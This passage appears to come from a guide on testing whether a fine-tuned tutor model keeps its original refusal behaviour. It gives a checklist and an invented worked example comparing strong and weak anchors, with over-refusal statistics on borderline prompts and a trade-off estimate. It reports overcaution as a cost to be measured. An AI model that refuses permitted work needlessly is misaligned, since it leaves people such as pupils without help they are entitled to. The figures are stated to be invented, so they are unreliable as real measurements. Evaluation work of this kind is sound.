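A developer can claim that an anchored model preserves the original's behaviour if the answer to each of these is yes:

1. Did the developer fix the original, the prompts and the margins before seeing any results?
2. Does the 90% interval for the difference lie inside the margin on harmful, borderline, ordinary and task-related prompts?
3. Is the flip rate close to the noise floor, with no subject standing out on new prompts?
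4. Did an open-ended comparison find no unwanted change in tone, advice or stance?
5. Do these results hold for the exact version that will be deployed, on prompts that played no part in choosing it?
6. Has the model still learned the task well enough to be worth deploying?

If any answer is no, the developer should correct the model or drop the claim that fine-tuning preserved its values. If the developer deploys the model uncorrected, they should declare the change and state its size, the reason for it and who approved it.

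Suppose the publisher has trained the tutor twice, once with a strong anchor and once with a weak one. The results below are invented and assume tests on 2,000 harmful, 3,000 borderline and 2,000 ordinary prompts. The brackets show the 90% interval for the difference from the original, in percentage points.

| Measure | Margin | Original | Strong anchor | Weak anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 2 points | 4.0% | 3.2% (−1.4 to −0.2) | 4.8% (0.1 to 1.5) |
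| Borderline prompts refused | 2 points | 7.0% | 12.0% (4.2 to 5.8) | 7.6% (0.0 to 1.2) |
| Ordinary prompts refused | 1 point | 1.0% | 1.4% (0.0 to 0.8) | 1.0% (−0.3 to 0.3) |
| Arithmetic problems solved | – | 48% | 61% | 62% |

The weak anchor passes all three tests. The strong anchor has a lower harm rate but fails on borderline prompts, where even the low end of the interval is twice the margin. The weak anchor flips 4.0% of borderline prompts and the strong anchor 7.7%, against a noise floor of 3.5%. If the remaining checks go well, the publisher can deploy the weak anchor and describe the original's refusal behaviour as preserved within the stated margins.

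The publisher might still prefer the strong anchor. Suppose pupils send 10,000 borderline questions and 50 harmful requests a month. Compared with the weak anchor, the strong anchor would prevent about 0.8 harmful answers a month and add about 440 needless refusals, or 550 for each harmful answer prevented. If the publisher considers one harmful answer worse than 550 needless refusals, it has a reason to choose the strong anchor, but it should then announce that the tutor refuses more than the original did.
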